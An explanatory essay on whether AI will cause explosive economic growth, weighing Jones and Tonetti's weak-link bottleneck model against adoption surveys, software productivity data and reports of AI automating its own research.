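*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth, roughly ten times as fast as today's, once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. It puts the chance of such growth this century at about one half if automation is nearly complete. One objection is that regulation, or a preference for things made by people, could keep large parts of the economy from being automated. The review considers this objection relatively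 weak because output could still rise enormously before reaching the limit this would impose.

### The tasks that are left

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford University, give the most detailed version of the opposite argument. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In the same way, a car's most fragile part limits its top speed, even if other parts could survive 300 miles an hour. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

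Production is rarely as strict as that. A company with slow accountants can partly make up for it with faster deliveries. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, the scarcest task completely determines output, as in a minimum. If σ is between 0 and 1, people can adjust to some extent, but every task remains essential. Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines could do a group of tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost while nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share s of all spending, then:

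*new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

They apply this to software, which is about 2% of the American economy, and to all mental work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be about a third of it.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from unlimited free software | Gain from unlimited free mental work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
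| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited mental work would raise output by less than a fifth. That is surprisingly little for an AI that could do any office job perfectly. But the calculation leaves out new inventions, which many people would expect from unlimited mental work. The result also depends heavily on σ. If σ were 1 or higher, unlimited output of even one task would make total output unlimited.

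Most of the gains come only once nearly all of the economy is automated. With σ at 0.3, unlimited automation of 95% of the economy multiplies output by 3.6, and raising the share to 99% doubles that output. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

But this limits how much output can rise, not how quickly. At 2% growth a year, output would take 65 years to reach 3.6 times its starting level. If automation produced the same rise over twenty years, growth would average 6.6% a year, and over ten years nearly 14%. The bottleneck argument therefore rules out several years of extraordinary growth only if automation is also slow.

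Jones and Tonetti base the speeds in their two simulations on history. They estimate that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed. In the first simulation, this pattern continues. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite incomes are impossible, so the model is no longer useful at that point.

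The historical estimates are shaky because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool how many tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what the tool reported, the advantage of machines over people in private business could be as low as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. They also warn that their numbers may change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives 13% for growth in 2040 in the fastest case, but its author still expects at least 30%, mainly on the view that automation will come sooner.

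Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a more basic objection. In Jones and Tonetti's model, all new ideas go into one pool, which improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, a task that holds back everything else becomes very profitable to automate, so companies would aim their research at it. Coey also notes that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that specifically improves AI.

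The point about aiming research applies well where the obstacle is technical. If robots can't wire a house, higher pay for electricians is a reason to build better robots. The point applies less well where the law requires a human judge, or a patient wants a human nurse. Models that are more favourable to rapid growth also handle such cases poorly. *GATE* (2025), a detailed model of AI automation, includes bottlenecks but uses a single fixed number to represent how human and AI work depend on each other. It leaves out rules that reserve jobs for people.

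A survey of this literature in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) includes a model in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Economists on both sides therefore largely accept that bottlenecks exist but disagree about how fast AI will remove them. Current growth rates do little to settle the disagreement, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one that never will.

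Jones argues that weak links may bring the dangers of misuse forward even as they delay benefits, because someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

### What companies report so far

The US Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses every two weeks, has the best official figures on adoption. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that 17.3% of businesses were using AI in November 2025 and 24.6% in late September and early October 2026. In health care and social assistance, the share rose from 18.1% to 27.6%. This slightly favours the fast view, because on the slow view we would expect a cautious, heavily regulated field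 to lag behind. However, the figures don't show whether the AI was helping with diagnosis or with paperwork.

Larger companies are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, breaks down the same survey by size and finds that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. These figures are averages over six rounds of the survey. They aren't comparable with figures from before November 2025, when the Bureau asked only about AI in producing goods or services. On that question, use rose from 3–5% in late 2023 to 7–13% by September 2025, depending on the size of the firm. Joining the two periods in one trend line would show a jump caused by the change in wording. The Bureau has since changed the question again.

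An increase of seven percentage points in under a year looks fast compared with electricity. Between 1909 and 1919, electric motors' share of American factory power rose by less than three points a year. But that share measured how much of the work motors did, whereas a firm counts as using AI if it uses any at all. The share of working hours that involve AI is a closer match. The original "AI as Normal Technology" essay cites an estimate that generative AI was involved in between 0.5% and 3.5% of American working hours in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors supplied 0.3% of factory power six years after the first one appeared and 5% after sixteen years.

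By this comparison, AI's early spread has been several times faster than electricity's. The comparison is crude, because an hour spent using AI is not an hour of work done by AI, and because counting from ChatGPT leaves out the decade of deep learning before it. Generality may not explain all of the speed. The IMF (2025) published an article calling the productivity gains from information technology unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early gains from steam, and suggesting that societies have become better at using new technologies. If that trend continues, AI should spread faster than electricity did even if it is an ordinary general-purpose technology.

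AI adoption is much further along than its effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of their firms used AI, a much higher share than in the Census, which covers many very small businesses and uses a different question. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but on average for only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said it had made no difference to their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

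The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and reduce employment by 0.7%. That productivity gain is about half a percentage point a year, which is useful but far below the 5% annual growth in American manufacturing in the 1920s. If the fast view is right, these executives have badly underestimated AI's effect on their own companies. They may have done so, since few of them would have planned around an AI that could replace most of their staff.

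Small firms also report wide use of AI but little full integration. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 people who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses. The share using AI rose from 56% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. Among users, 93% reported a positive effect, while 84% said AI had not changed their number of staff. People who attend such a programme are probably keener on new methods than most, so the gap between use and integration is more informative than the 86%.

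The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect rapid adoption without a matching rise in profit. Companies in the dip of a productivity J-curve would also report this pattern, whether or not they later recovered.

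Software development should be the easiest field for AI to spread through quickly, because the work is already digital, programs can check much of it automatically, and programmers are comfortable with new tools. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how both figures could be right. Suppose a release takes 100 days, and AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast without affecting anything else. For releases to become 30% more frequent, the total has to fall to 77 days, which happens if coding originally took 36 of the 100:

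*36 ÷ 2.8 + 64 = 77 days*

Deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and getting it approved would take the other 64 days. Nobody measured the split this way, and more coding activity is not the same as faster coding. But the result fits the bottleneck argument very well, and it comes from the occupation in which AI is strongest. Supporters of the fast view can explain it only by adding that later systems will take over the other 64 days too.

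The best evidence on the other side is AI developers' revenue, which Todd found had been growing several-fold a year. Customers who got nothing from AI might pay for a trial but would be unlikely to keep increasing their spending at that rate. So the revenue suggests that heavy use is growing much faster than the Census share of firms using AI, in which a company counts the same whether it spends a hundred dollars or a million.

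Revenue measures what customers pay, though, not what they gain. When a company spends more on AI in the hope of future savings, the developer's revenue rises at once, but the company's own profits may rise only later, if at all. Fast-growing revenue therefore supports the fast view about adoption, while the profit and software figures support the slow view about effects. Both views are compatible with ordinary economic growth and low unemployment so far. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the economy changes dramatically only after AI has greatly accelerated its own development.

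### AI that works on AI

Baily and colleagues distinguish three kinds of invention. The light bulb brought one-off gains, the electric dynamo brought continuing gains, and the microscope changed research by letting scientists discover things they could not otherwise have seen. They argue that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, but they still expect businesses to take a long time to absorb it.

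AI can already help to write the programs, run the experiments and analyse the results that go into better AI, whereas a microscope could help biologists discover bacteria but do very little to design the next microscope. This is the strongest reason to think that AI's generality is new. Using AI for AI research also avoids most of the delays in Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since AI laboratories have expert users, face little regulation of their internal research and don't have to rebuild factories before trying a new model.

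Narayanan and Kapoor are not persuaded. They expect AI's role in its own development to keep growing gradually, as it has for years, and they think no improvement in a system's design can remove obstacles outside the system. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

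The AI Futures Project's forecast centres on AI self-improvement, which in 2025 it expected to begin within two to ten years. It expects no discontinuity and agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the automation of research will increase gradually, but it argues that gradual change can still be extremely fast.

The best public measurements come from Anthropic, which has tried to track how much of its own research AI does. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work and has a commercial interest in the result, so 26% should be treated as a rough estimate. Those two problems are less likely to explain the large rise since February.

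Jones and Tonetti's formula lets us estimate the speed-up if AI did 26% of the research in unlimited amounts and at no cost, while people did the rest as before. The pace of research would rise by 35% if σ is 0.5, and by 14% if it is 0.3. The real gain is probably smaller, since Claude still needs supervision and computing time. Both sides should therefore have expected the lack of a doubling at this stage. It is evidence against the view that automating a quarter of research would be enough for a runaway process, but not against AI Futures Project's forecast of what nearly complete automation would do.

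The process sustains itself only if each improvement speeds up research more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one. Jones and Tonetti's model applies a version of this condition to the whole economy. Based on earlier research on scientists' productivity, they assume that when the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep the stock growing at the same percentage rate. Growth therefore accelerates if a doubling of ideas makes research ten times as plentiful, but slows if it makes research only twice as plentiful and nothing else makes up the difference.

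Nobody knows whether eight is the right number for AI. Coey suggests that AI could lower it by making earlier ideas easier to find and combine. The number could be higher if experiments need so much computing power that extra AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for results. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. People and investment therefore still have to supply much of the acceleration.

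Anthropic's measurements should become more informative as Claude leads a larger share of research. If that share reached 60%, the maximum speed-up under the same formula would be about 1.5 times with σ at 0.3, and 2.5 times with σ at 0.5. A larger and lasting speed-up would suggest that AI was also removing bottlenecks in the remaining 40%, as AI Futures Project expects. If the pace of research hardly changed, something other than the work Claude led would most likely be limiting progress.
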